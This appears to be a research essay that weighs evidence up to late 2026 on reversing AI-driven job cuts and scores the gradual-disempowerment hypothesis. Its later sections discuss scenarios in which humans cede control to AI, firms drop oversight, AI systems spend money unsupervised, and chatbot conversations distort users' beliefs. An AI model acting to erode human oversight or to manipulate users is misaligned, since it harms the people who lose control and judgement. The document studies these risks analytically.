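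Researchers could test for this loop using sudden staff shortages, such as a strike at a call-centre contractor. If bot use stays higher after the agents return, and more customers say a week later that their problem is unsolved, a lack of human agents is driving use. If use stays higher but problems are getting solved, customers may have discovered that the bot is good.

Returning to human agents looks fairly cheap for the firm. Support agents need less training than lawyers or accountants, and Klarna shortened it further by recruiting people who already knew the product. Agents who still work with an AI assistant may also keep some of what they learned from it. Customers' losses are harder to recover, since someone who gave up disputing a wrongly charged fee in 2024 doesn't get the money back when the phone line improves in 2026.

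Companies that brought back human customer service did not always restore the same service. Commonwealth Bank staff could keep their jobs, so size, pay and location need not have changed except where people chose redundancy. Klarna restarted with two remote agents and later described a part-time pool, and it has given no sign that the new service matches the old one in hours or pay. Siemiatkowski has promised human contact both to everyone who wants it and as a VIP experience. If the queue for a person gets long, Klarna will have to choose between those promises, and customers disputing a debt need access for everyone more than they need VIP treatment.

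## Rehiring and other returns of human work

Many employers, including Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank, have brought people back to do work that they had given, or planned to give, to AI. This human re-entry, whether through rehiring, new hiring or a rule, is the best evidence that delegation can be reversed. If it were very hard to reverse, few employers would manage to do so, and only at great expense. Many have managed it, although published figures exaggerate the number, and some are no better able to work without a model afterward.

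### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that the company had hired 350 veteran engineers over the previous three years, after automated quality systems fell short of its expectations. Many were former employees and others came from suppliers, according to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. The engineers run mandatory design reviews, train younger staff and reprogram AI tools.

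Headlines about Ford "rehiring" these engineers are only partly right. *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* (Rosenholtz) quotes a statement in which Ford said it had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", so some of them had never left. In its own account of its quality drive, Ford (2026) says it hired roughly 300 veterans and doesn't mention AI falling short. *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) dates the hiring to June, which makes a gradual effort look like a sudden reversal.

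Ford also doesn't seem to have dismissed engineers to make room for AI. Charles Poon, who runs its hardware engineering, said many of the most experienced engineers had retired or left before anyone built their knowledge into the AI systems (Moore, 2026, *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality*).

The public accounts don't identify the AI system that fell short at Ford, so the case is weak evidence about language models in particular. Ford's best-known inspection tools are vision systems. MENA TECH's *Ford Uses Two Different AI Systems for Quality Control in Its Factories* describes one that analyzes live video and another that analyzes smartphone pictures, both to detect faults such as the wrong trim or a loose electrical connection. But Ford still praises its smartphone system and uses it in 33 plants, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray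 beard’ engineers*. Poon's admission was about the belief that feeding Ford's design requirements to AI would by itself produce a good car.

Within a year, Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car buyers. The veterans can't account for all of that improvement, because Ford had also replaced about two thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing, brought suppliers in earlier and overhauled its software testing. The largest improvement was in infotainment, which probably owed more to the software work than to the veterans' knowledge of mechanical failures. Ford also remained the most recalled carmaker in America.

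Ford could find these people because they had spent decades learning the job before the new tools arrived, and because suppliers had kept employing engineers like them. It could also afford them. Rogelberg puts the cost of Ford's recalls at $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. If each of the 350 engineers cost $250,000 a year, together they would cost less than 2% of that. A firm whose missing expertise causes smaller or less visible losses would find the expense harder to justify.

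### How many workers have employers asked back?

Most of the figures on rehiring come from companies that sell hiring or workforce-planning services. SHL, which sells staff assessment tests, published the most quoted survey in October 2026. It polled 1,029 American and 1,007 British workers online, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026). Robert Half, a staffing company, surveyed hiring managers in the US and in Canada. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* covers the Canadian results and an earlier survey by Orgvue, a workforce-planning software company. Careerminds, whose software helps employers plan workforce changes, surveyed human resources leaders. CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* reports the results.

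| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SHL, June–July 2026 | 2,036 employed adults | 19% of Americans and 13% of Britons said AI had replaced them and the same employer had then asked them back |
| Robert Half, US, July 2026 | Hiring managers | 32% of those whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI later reinstated the same or similar ones |
| Robert Half, Canada | 1,365 hiring managers | 34% on much the same question |
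| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 HR leaders who had made layoffs in the past year | 36% of organisations with AI-led layoffs had refilled more than half the jobs |
| Orgvue, 2025 | More than 1,000 senior leaders | 39% had cut jobs because of AI, and 55% of those called it the wrong decision |

SHL's figure is too high to be a believable estimate of how often this happens. In the US, 19% of the roughly 160 million employed people would be about 30 million. Hong reports figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that employers cited AI in about 176,000 announced job cuts from the start of 2025 to October 2026. Many employers cut jobs without announcing it or giving a reason, but that can hardly explain a gap of 170 to one.

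Payroll data make the figure look even less likely. People have to leave a job before they can be rehired, and the rate at which people quit or lose their jobs has fallen at all ages since 2022. Growing employment at the firms Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied wouldn't rule the figure out, because someone who loses a job and gets it back leaves the total unchanged. The British figure has a similar problem. ManpowerGroup's *UK Talent Shortage 2026* (2026) found that only 10% of UK employers were using AI and automation to replace staff, and those employers presumably replaced only some of their staff.

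SHL's respondents may have understood "replaced by AI" loosely, for example as software taking over part of a job before a temporary contract ended. The survey also counted invitations to return, so it doesn't show how many people accepted. The 19% is a share of all the American respondents, though the headline of Hong's article says that nearly 20% of US workers *replaced by AI* are getting such invitations.

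The results in Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* are more plausible but easy to misread in the same way. The company says that "3 in 10 employers" cut jobs after adopting AI and later restored them. In the Census supplement that Bonney and colleagues analysed, only 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI. If 32% of those firms restored the jobs, that would be about six firms in 1,000, rather than the 300 that "3 in 10 employers" suggests.

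Some of those reversals may have had little to do with AI. Of the managers who reinstated jobs, 40% said the work needed institutional knowledge that AI couldn't replace, but 39% cited rising business demand. A company might cut ten analysts because sales are poor, tell investors that AI can do their work, and hire again when sales recover. In a Resume.org survey covered by NJBIA's *Survey Finds 6 in 10 Companies Make AI the Scapegoat for Layoffs*, 59% of hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders".

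Regret is even harder to interpret. Careerminds reports that nine in ten HR leaders regret AI-driven layoffs, but only 12.3% said the layoffs had caused bigger problems than they were meant to solve. Most of the regret must therefore be fairly mild, or concern how the firm handled the cuts.

### What employment records show

The best job-history data come from Visier, a company that analyses employers' staff records. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that Visier followed 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off staff later returned to the same employer. The rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but rose recently, and Visier couldn't explain why. Since most of this rehiring would have happened without language models, only the increase could be evidence about AI.

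Visier's 5.3% is consistent with Robert Half's results. If a bank dismisses 100 analysts and takes back five, Visier records a 5% return rate, while the bank's hiring manager can truthfully tell Robert Half that it reinstated some jobs. Visier's figure also excludes new people the bank hires to do the same work. If the 5.3% rate applied to the 176,000 announced cuts, about 9,000 people would have returned to their old employer.

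Visier's records cover layoffs for any reason and end in 2025, so they can't show how often firms have reversed AI-related cuts. But reversals can be quick. People Matters reports that 52.1% of HR leaders in the Careerminds survey said their organisations had rehired within six months. Few of the dismissed staff would have lost much skill in that time.

### Who does the work afterwards

A job can return without the person who used to do it, and the difference matters for fallback capacity:

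| Who does the work now | Example | Effect on fallback capacity |
|---|---|---|
| The same people | The Commonwealth Bank agents who stayed | Mostly preserved |
| Experienced people from elsewhere | The engineers Ford hired from suppliers | Restored at the firm, but the supplier has lost them |
| Cheaper or offshore staff | A claims team that reopens abroad | Restored if they learn the whole job |
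| Supervisors of the model | A former claims handler who audits its decisions | Little, unless they still handle some claims unaided |

Surveys that ask about "the same or similar" jobs combine all of these. The research firm Forrester predicted in late 2025 that employers would quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, and that most would hire cheaper staff abroad, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026). If that forecast came true, the former staff would gain nothing, but the employer would regain fallback capacity because an offshore team could do the work without a model.

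Rehired workers who supervise a model are the hardest group to assess. Robert Half's Australian director told Information Age that returning jobs often come with redesigned responsibilities and more oversight. A former claims handler, for example, starts such a job knowing how to settle a claim. After three years of only approving the model's decisions, they may be as rusty as if they had never returned, and a replacement who joins later may never learn how to settle one.

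The returns also seem to favour experienced people. In Robert Half's US research, 35% of hiring managers were putting more emphasis on experienced staff over beginners. A firm that brings back its senior analysts but still doesn't hire juniors can work without a model today, but it has done nothing to train their replacements. Ford did better here because its veterans also teach, and IBM says it is expanding junior hiring.

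### What it costs to return

Many workers whom AI replaced want better terms if they return. Of those in SHL's survey, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted guarantees about job security and 40% wanted to know how the employer would use AI in their job. Among the Americans, 30% wanted an apology or an acknowledgement from the company's leaders. Only 8% would refuse to return on any terms. If these percentages are based on everyone who reported an invitation to return, they cover about 330 people, and the doubts about how those people understood the question apply here too. The survey also covers only what workers wanted, and nobody has published what returning workers got.

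Bussewitz reports that Brooks Holtom, the management professor, advises people to ask for a one-year renewable contract that compensates them if the employer ends it early. Such terms would work against self-reinforcing dependence by making the employer's next attempt to replace these workers more expensive, but only while the contract lasted.

A Careerminds survey comes closest to measuring whether laying people off and rehiring costs more than keeping them. A third of the employers surveyed said they had spent more on restaffing than their AI layoffs had saved, according to Gadget Review's *The AI Boomerang*. These are HR leaders' own estimates, and they may leave out mistakes their firms made while short of staff and any useful work the AI did.

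As with the insurer that replaced its claims handlers, the result depends heavily on when the firm rehires. Suppose a firm replaces an analyst paid $80,000 a year with software that costs $10,000 a year. Severance and recruitment cost $30,000, and the analyst wants 20% more to return. If the firm rehires the analyst after six months, it has saved $35,000, or $5,000 after severance and recruitment, and the pay rise uses that up in about four months. If it rehires after two years, it is $110,000 ahead after the same costs, and the pay rise takes almost seven years to use that up.

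Quick reversals are therefore the most likely to lose money, although the skills are still there to recover. In this example, waiting makes returning look cheaper because the calculation assumes that the analyst is still available and still good at the job, which becomes less likely every year. In the Careerminds survey, 32.9% of HR leaders said they had lost critical skills through AI-driven layoffs, and 28.1% said their remaining staff couldn't fill the gap.

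### When a rule brings people back

Some institutions have required human work without first finding that AI performed poorly. In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026).

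Schools can do this without much difficulty because they still have teachers, textbooks and exams that don't depend on a model. They can't easily control homework, where students are most tempted to use AI. The bans may also prevent some useful practice, since a complete ban rules out every use of AI. A Stanford review described in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026) found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

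The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will instead let authors use AI as much as they like in 2027, but one author must explain the work in a video. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The video requirement is meant to preserve the understanding that people need to check the work they delegate to a model.

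The video rule hasn't discouraged people from submitting papers. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years, even though the new rules also limit each author to five papers. An author could probably also use AI to prepare a convincing video, so live questions would be a stricter test. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) describes a similar proposal by a group of theory faculty that academic hiring committees consider only a few of a candidate's papers and test how well the candidate understands them.

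School districts and conferences can impose such rules because, like exam boards and aviation regulators, they control something people want.

### Will the reversals last?

Many employers cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do. Nita Chhinzer, a management professor, says in Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026) that companies made cuts before any savings had arrived. More than half of the large companies that Gartner advises had a target for savings from AI, according to SmarterArticles. If the employers that made cuts were wrong only about when the savings would arrive, they may cut the same jobs again.

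AI agents have improved greatly since the first of these returns. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

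A design studio can use these figures to see why a sensible reversal in 2025 might not be sensible now. Suppose it gives every project to an agent, checking a result takes a fifth as long as doing the project by hand, and people redo each failure. The cost of the agent itself is negligible. The human work per 100 projects, measured in projects' worth of time, is

$$20 + 100(1-s)$$

where $s$ is the agent's success rate. At 2.5%, this comes to 117.5, so the studio would do better to ignore the agent. At 21% it is 99, which is hardly worth the trouble. At 41.3% it is about 79, and the studio needs a fifth fewer people. Those who remain still do 59 of the 100 projects themselves, so their skills would survive. With a 90% success rate, they would do only ten.

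The index doesn't test everything that made employers change their minds. Its freelance projects come with a brief and end when the client accepts the result, whereas managers in the Robert Half survey often said they had missed people's relationships and knowledge of the firm. Better models will probably help least with those. They should help more where AI needed too much checking, a problem 38% of the same managers mentioned.

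Employers haven't become more cautious overall. They cited AI in 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. Even Gartner, which forecasts that AI-related layoffs will often fail, expects that by 2029 employers will need to rehire only 30% of the people they replaced.

The returns so far are good evidence that firms can take work back within a few years of delegating it. They can't show whether the same firms could do so in 2036, because nearly everyone who came back had learned the work before language models could do it. Researchers could track the jobs restored in 2025 and 2026 to see which ones employers cut again as models improve, and who is available if those employers want people back a second time. By then, most of Ford's veterans will have retired for good, and Ford will have to rely on the younger engineers those veterans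 are now training.

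## Gradual disempowerment predictions compared with the record

Kulveit and colleagues make no dated forecasts, so their argument can't be tested against a deadline. But they describe the process in enough detail to imply what its early signs would be. Firms would feel competitive pressure to drop human oversight, and they would invest less in people's skills before AI could replace those people. Workers' share of national income would shrink. Economic, cultural and political changes would reinforce one another, and attempts to correct them would be weak.

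Ordinary technology adoption can produce much of this too. Tractors reduced the demand for farmhands, and railway companies spent heavily on politicians. A prediction that comes true therefore supports the disempowerment hypothesis only if it was less likely to come true otherwise:

$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(O\mid E)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(O)}\times\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid O)}$$

$D$ is the hypothesis that AI is leading to gradual disempowerment, $O$ is ordinary adoption, and $E$ is the evidence. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose firms that use AI heavily grow faster than other firms. If this finding was 80% likely under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds of disempowerment don't change. If it was 80% likely under disempowerment and 40% under ordinary adoption, the odds of disempowerment double.

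Most of the likelihood ratios are bound to be close to 1 for now. The gradual disempowerment argument is mainly about AI that can outperform people at nearly all cognitive work, and the two hypotheses make similar predictions until AI reaches that level. This limits how much alarming data can support the argument and how much reassuring data can count against it.

### Are firms dropping human oversight?

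Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to those willing to "cede substantial control to AI systems". A decline in checking would not be enough to support this prediction, because firms would also check less if AI were an ordinary tool that was getting more reliable. Stronger evidence would be firms dropping checks they still think they need because their rivals have dropped them.

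There isn't much sign of gradual disempowerment yet. Most firms that use AI still use it only to help with tasks, and software teams' review time has kept pace with their output. Oversight has weakened among some cancer specialists and at Anthropic, whose staff can't read everything their agents produce, but neither case is evidence that competition caused the weakening.

Evidence on whether heavy adopters outgrow other firms mostly predates language models. In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) found that US firms that invested more in AI in the 2010s grew faster, especially if they were already large. Their workforces grew along with their sales, which looks like ordinary adoption. Most executives in a more recent survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity, so AI can't have given most firms much of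 an advantage.

To test whether competition erodes oversight, researchers would need to compare firms that use AI equally heavily but check it to different degrees. Even a large growth advantage for AI users wouldn't test this claim. Suppose two insurers both use a model for every claim, but only one has a person approve each payment above $500. If that insurer loses customers to its lower-priced rival and then abandons the checks, competition has eroded oversight. Competition could also protect oversight, if the rival pays so many fraudulent claims that it has to raise its prices.

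### Cuts in skills before automation arrives

Anticipatory disinvestment is easier to distinguish from ordinary adoption, at least in principle, because it means that firms stop training people before a machine can do the work rather than afterwards.

Employers have hired fewer beginners in jobs exposed to AI, although economists dispute AI's role, and some companies seem to have cut jobs before AI had saved them any money. Both findings are somewhat more likely under the disempowerment hypothesis, but a company that cuts analysts in anticipation of AI hasn't necessarily cut their training first. Companies have also reversed hiring plans within months, so the expectations behind those plans don't seem very firm. A likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in favor of the hypothesis seems fair.

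### Labour's share of income

*Gradual Disempowerment* says that the labour share of US GDP has been "remarkably stable at around 60%" for over a century, and that AI could push it towards zero. On the official US measure, the share wasn't stable even before language models. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, reports that it fell from 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

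News reports also use a lower figure, employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts it at 49.6% in the same quarter and says 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure leaves out the earnings of the self-employed, so it shouldn't be compared with the 60% in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Both measures are at record lows, though. In an economy of about $33 trillion, each percentage point is about $330 billion a year.

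Most of the fall in the labor share came too early for language models to have caused it. The share was 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level when Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) came out in June, and it has dropped another point since the start of the year. Together, these drops make up less than three of the 11 points lost since 2000, so roughly three quarters of the decline happened before the pandemic, well before ChatGPT.

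*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, by economists at the New York Fed, argues that the recent part of the fall is ordinary too. The labour share usually rises in a recession and falls during the recovery, and it did so again this time. The decline also happened within industries, and almost none of it came from output moving to industries that pay out a smaller share in wages. The comparison with past cycles is useful, but the finding about industries does little to rule out AI as a cause, because a law firm that replaced its trainees with AI would also lower the labour share within its industry. The economists thought the share might rise again if the expansion lasted long enough. Instead it fell by a point in two quarters, though the Bureau often revises recent figures.

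Part of the long decline in the labour share is an accounting effect. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein cites research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that attributes about a third of the decline to changes in how business owners take their income. If a dentist who owns a practice stops paying herself a salary and takes the money as profit, the labour share falls even though she does the same work for the same money.

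Bernstein's simple rule for the rest is that the labour share falls when productivity grows faster than pay after inflation. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4% and real hourly pay by 0.7%. That 1.7-point gap implies a drop of roughly 0.9 percentage points in the labour share. But productivity growth was close to its average of 2.2% since 1947, so the slow growth in pay is what needs explaining. Bernstein points out that war-induced inflation has been outpacing wages, which has nothing to do with AI. Hours worked rose slightly over the year, and Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quotes the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr as saying there has been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far.

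Slowly rising pay is consistent with the disempowerment argument, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of "relative disempowerment" in which people stay prosperous or even get richer but have less and less influence over the economy. ITIF, a technology think tank, objects in *The false panic over workers declining share of income* (2026) that the gains haven't gone to shareholders either. From early 2015 to early 2026, firms' net dividend and interest payments grew 52%, while the income of households and government grew 72%. Companies kept most of the growth in profits to reinvest.

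This is a good reply to someone worried about inequality but a poor one to Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about who directs economic resources. If a company spends $10 billion on data centres instead of wages, its managers decide what the money buys, rather than its employees.

If a record low in the labour share was 60% likely under the disempowerment hypothesis and 50% likely under ordinary adoption, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. It can't be much higher, because the share had already been falling for over two decades. The share of GDP that goes to consumer spending would be a more specific test, because Kulveit and colleagues expect households to lose purchasing power as they lose wages.

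### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to spend the money on shaping policy, and then to profit more from that policy. The spending has happened. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. But any large industry would do the same when lawmakers threaten to regulate it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves cite the tobacco companies, which campaigned for decades. The spending therefore matters less than whether it changes policy in the companies' favor.

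The AI industry's heavy campaign spending mostly failed in the November 2026 elections and didn't win it a friendly Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while pro-safety groups did well. Democrats won both houses. Reuters reports that the elections "swung partly on a backlash" to the rapid building of AI infrastructure, whereas Transformer thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

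An AI company was also funding the more successful side, so voters didn't simply defeat AI money. Anthropic had announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Companies that disagree about regulation partly cancel out each other's influence. If they later agreed, voters might find them much harder to beat. The new Congress also hasn't passed anything yet, and President Trump would have to sign any law.

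*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens that AI systems process, describes a slower kind of political feedback. It compares governments that depend on taxes from AI companies with those that depend on oil money, and recommends introducing the tax before governments lose the incentive to serve their citizens. It overstates the comparison by claiming, falsely, that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway is also an exception, since it stayed democratic after it found oil. But Norway was already a stable democracy, which suggests that acting early is sensible. US federal revenue still comes mainly from individual income and payroll taxes, so this feedback has hardly started.

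The tax itself could weaken citizens' influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people come to live on payments from the state, the state gains economic power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. They call this "shifting the burden". If a benefit fully replaces a household's wages, its income stays the same, but its members can't go on strike if the government cuts the benefit.

### Early signs in culture

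The most relevant evidence on culture comes from Sharma and colleagues, who looked for signs of situational disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. These conversations were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters, and became more common over time. Users also tended to rate them more highly than other conversations.

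The high ratings fit Kulveit and colleagues' concern that AI will help harmful ideas spread by making them more appealing. However, a conversation that could distort someone's judgement may not have done so, and people have always liked flattering advice. Sharma and colleagues suggest that society as a whole could be affected if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less well. That would be an example of economic pressure changing culture, but counting troubling conversations doesn't test whether it happens.

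### Scoring the predictions

People have also corrected some uses of AI outside elections. Firms have rehired workers, Spain has given customers of large companies a right to reach a person, and the two largest US school districts have restricted students' use of AI. These corrections are small compared with the growth in AI use, but there would probably be fewer of them if people were already unable to push back.

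The likelihood ratios below are rough judgements, and reasonable people could choose others. A ratio above 1 favours the disempowerment hypothesis.

| Prediction | Evidence up to late 2026 | Verdict | Ratio | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition makes firms drop oversight | Most firms use AI as an aid; some heavy users can't check all its work | Not shown | 0.9 | Low |
| Firms cut investment in skills before automation arrives | Fewer beginners in exposed jobs, but hiring plans change quickly | Partly met | 1.3 | Low |
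| Labour's share of income falls | Record low, but most of the fall came before language models | Met, mostly for other reasons | 1.2 | Medium |
| Economic, political and cultural effects reinforce one another | Heavy campaign spending with poor results; a few troubling conversations | Not shown | 0.8 | Low |
| Collective correction is weak | Rehiring, new rules and a voter backlash | Mostly not met so far | 0.7 | Medium |

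Multiplying the five ratios gives about 0.8. Someone who gave disempowerment a 20% chance before seeing this evidence should now give it about 16%. If they took the labour share more seriously and gave it a ratio of 2, they would end up at about 25%. The multiplication treats the predictions as independent, but they aren't, since the voter backlash counts against two of them. So the record to date is a poor reason to be much more or much less worried than in January 2025.

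### Scenarios that give dates

In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI after it reaches general human ability, and go extinct as a result. He placed 80% of that risk, or a 40% chance overall, between 2030 and 2040. In that scenario, the last people would die between 2040 and 2050.

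Nothing that happened by 2026 could refute this prediction. The sign to look for under Critch's mechanism is automated industries becoming able to sustain an economy that doesn't need people. Mines, power stations, chip factories and transport would all have to run and repair themselves, because if any one of them still needed human technicians, the others couldn't keep going without people. So far, firms use AI mostly for office work. Both Critch's mechanism and ordinary adoption predict that at this stage, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1. The early 2030s will provide a much better test.

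*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which governments keep rushing to deal with visible emergencies and neglect the slow loss of people's economic role. Elections continue, but the winners ratify what algorithms recommend.

*Policy myopia* predicts that politicians will notice visible problems, which can already be tested. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) reports that candidates campaigned on children's use of chatbots, utility bills blamed on data centres, and job losses. Chatbots and bills are visible problems. Job losses fit this prediction less well, because reduced hiring is among the slowest and least visible economic harms.

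### Would society slide without a fight?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for showing a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". They include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it, such as protest, regulation and conflict between groups. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology that opens a door, leaving people to decide whether to walk through it.

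Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. If customers expect their bank to fail, they withdraw their money, which makes it fail. Fear of advanced AI could similarly provoke an upheaval before such AI exists, which Jedlička calls a social singularity. A backlash against data centres in 2026 is a small example of people acting partly on what they expect.

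The criticism is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about who would fight whom, but they do consider opposing forces. They devote part of the paper to the objection that the state, the economy and culture could keep one another in check, and reply that such checks can backfire, as with the household that comes to depend on benefits. Jedlička also says that they overlook the effect of expectations, but anticipatory disinvestment works in much the same way as the run on the bank, so expectations can speed up disempowerment as well as provoke resistance to it.

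Conflict might not restore people's influence either. A government frightened by unrest could use AI to predict and suppress protests, which is one of the dangers Kulveit and colleagues describe. Jedlička's argument is a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show who would win a conflict.

### Will AI complement workers?

Many economists expect AI to make people's work more valuable. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), the labour economist David Autor argues that AI could let people with less training do more expert work, much as nurse practitioners now do some work that only doctors used to do. If so, workers should keep a large share of income and the influence that comes with it.

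A standard economic model shows what this depends on. Suppose workers start with 60% of income, and machines then do $m$ times as much as before. The workers' share becomes

$$s=\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.4\,m^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}}$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily machines can replace people. If machine work doubles, the labour share of income rises to 75% when replacing people is hard ($\sigma=0.5$) and falls to about 51% when it is easy ($\sigma=2$). Wages rise in both cases, by 56% and 17% respectively. We therefore can't tell from rising wages whether AI complements workers or is starting to replace them. A falling labour share is more informative, but only if AI caused the fall.

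AI could also go from complementing workers to replacing them. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the work of Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow as AI automates more tasks, then collapse shortly before it has automated all of them. For example, an architect might earn more each year as AI takes over drawings, permits and cost estimates, because clients still need her to talk to the builders. Clients would no longer need her once AI could do that too.

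This reply makes the hypothesis harder to test, because the hypothesis can then accommodate both rising and falling wages. Tracking the share of tasks that still need a person would help. If AI keeps taking over tasks in a job but that share levels off at, say, 30%, the collapse won't happen. The complementarity view has been reasonably accurate up to 2026, when most firms still used AI as an aid. Whether it will hold depends on what future models can't do, which we can't infer from 2026 economic data.

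### Will competition and voting correct the drift?

Barr thinks much depends on whether AI companies keep competing. If they do, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" that helps small businesses, and the gains could spread widely. If a handful of companies win, the gains will go mostly to their owners. Competition between AI vendors would probably help against a monopoly, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about competition between the firms that use AI, which cheaper AI intensifies. A small bakery with an inexpensive AI bookkeeper can compete better with a chain, but it is also less likely to employ a human bookkeeper.

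Another hope is that people whose labour lost its value could live off their investments and still influence the economy as owners and consumers. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison has limits, because the aristocrats lost power to other people and mostly stayed comfortable, but it suggests that owning assets at the start of a rapid change doesn't guarantee influence at the end.

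The midterms are the best evidence that voters will correct the drift, because candidates took up voters' worry and heavy spending didn't stop them. The standard reply is that people could make corrections early and still lose influence later. They can push back in 2026 because firms still need workers and governments still need taxpayers, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that influence to disappear.

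The reply is correct. If the disempowerment hypothesis allows for successful corrections now, they can't count strongly against it, which is why the ratio for weak correction is 0.7 and not 0.1. But by the same reasoning, its supporters can't treat a failed correction in 2026 as strong evidence for it. The reply also implies that corrections should become harder as AI does more of the work. Researchers could test this by comparing regions. If voters in regions where AI has replaced many workers get as much of what they ask for as voters elsewhere, that would count strongly against the hypothesis.

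Early corrections can also outlast the conditions that made them possible. A law that requires human judges, or gives every citizen a share of AI profits, is easier to defend than to pass. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and countries would gain by getting around such limits, so these laws might still erode. But their argument is weaker if people use the influence they have today, and the elections suggest that some voters want to.

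### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues asked for a set of measurements that would make all this easier to judge. Some of them have close equivalents in the existing data, while others have only partial ones:

| What they asked for | Closest evidence here | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Official US figures | Why it changes |
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | The same figures | They don't separate AI from other capital |
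| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Automation in Claude use; agent hours at Anthropic | Importance of the decisions |
| Unsupervised spending by AI | Firms' spending on language models | Money that the models themselves spend |
| AI's influence on users | Sharma and colleagues' conversations | Other vendors and lasting effects |
| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | The 2026 midterms | Whether laws follow |

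The amount a company spends on AI doesn't show how much spending it delegates to AI. A company that pays $7 million a year for language models may not let them spend any money, while one that pays $50,000 may let an agent choose all its suppliers. Firms could measure delegated spending fairly easily, because their payment systems record who approved each purchase. They could report the share of spending that no person approved and the largest payment an AI system made by itself.

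A few researchers have taken steps towards an overall index. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). The scale is conceptual, with no method for calculating a country's score. According to the paper itself, a single number would also hide how people share influence among themselves. A country where a thousand executives direct everything and one where all adults have some say might both get 0.7. Sharma and colleagues have actual measurements, but they are of individual conversations and don't show how much influence a country's citizens have, since citizens could all think clearly and still have no power.

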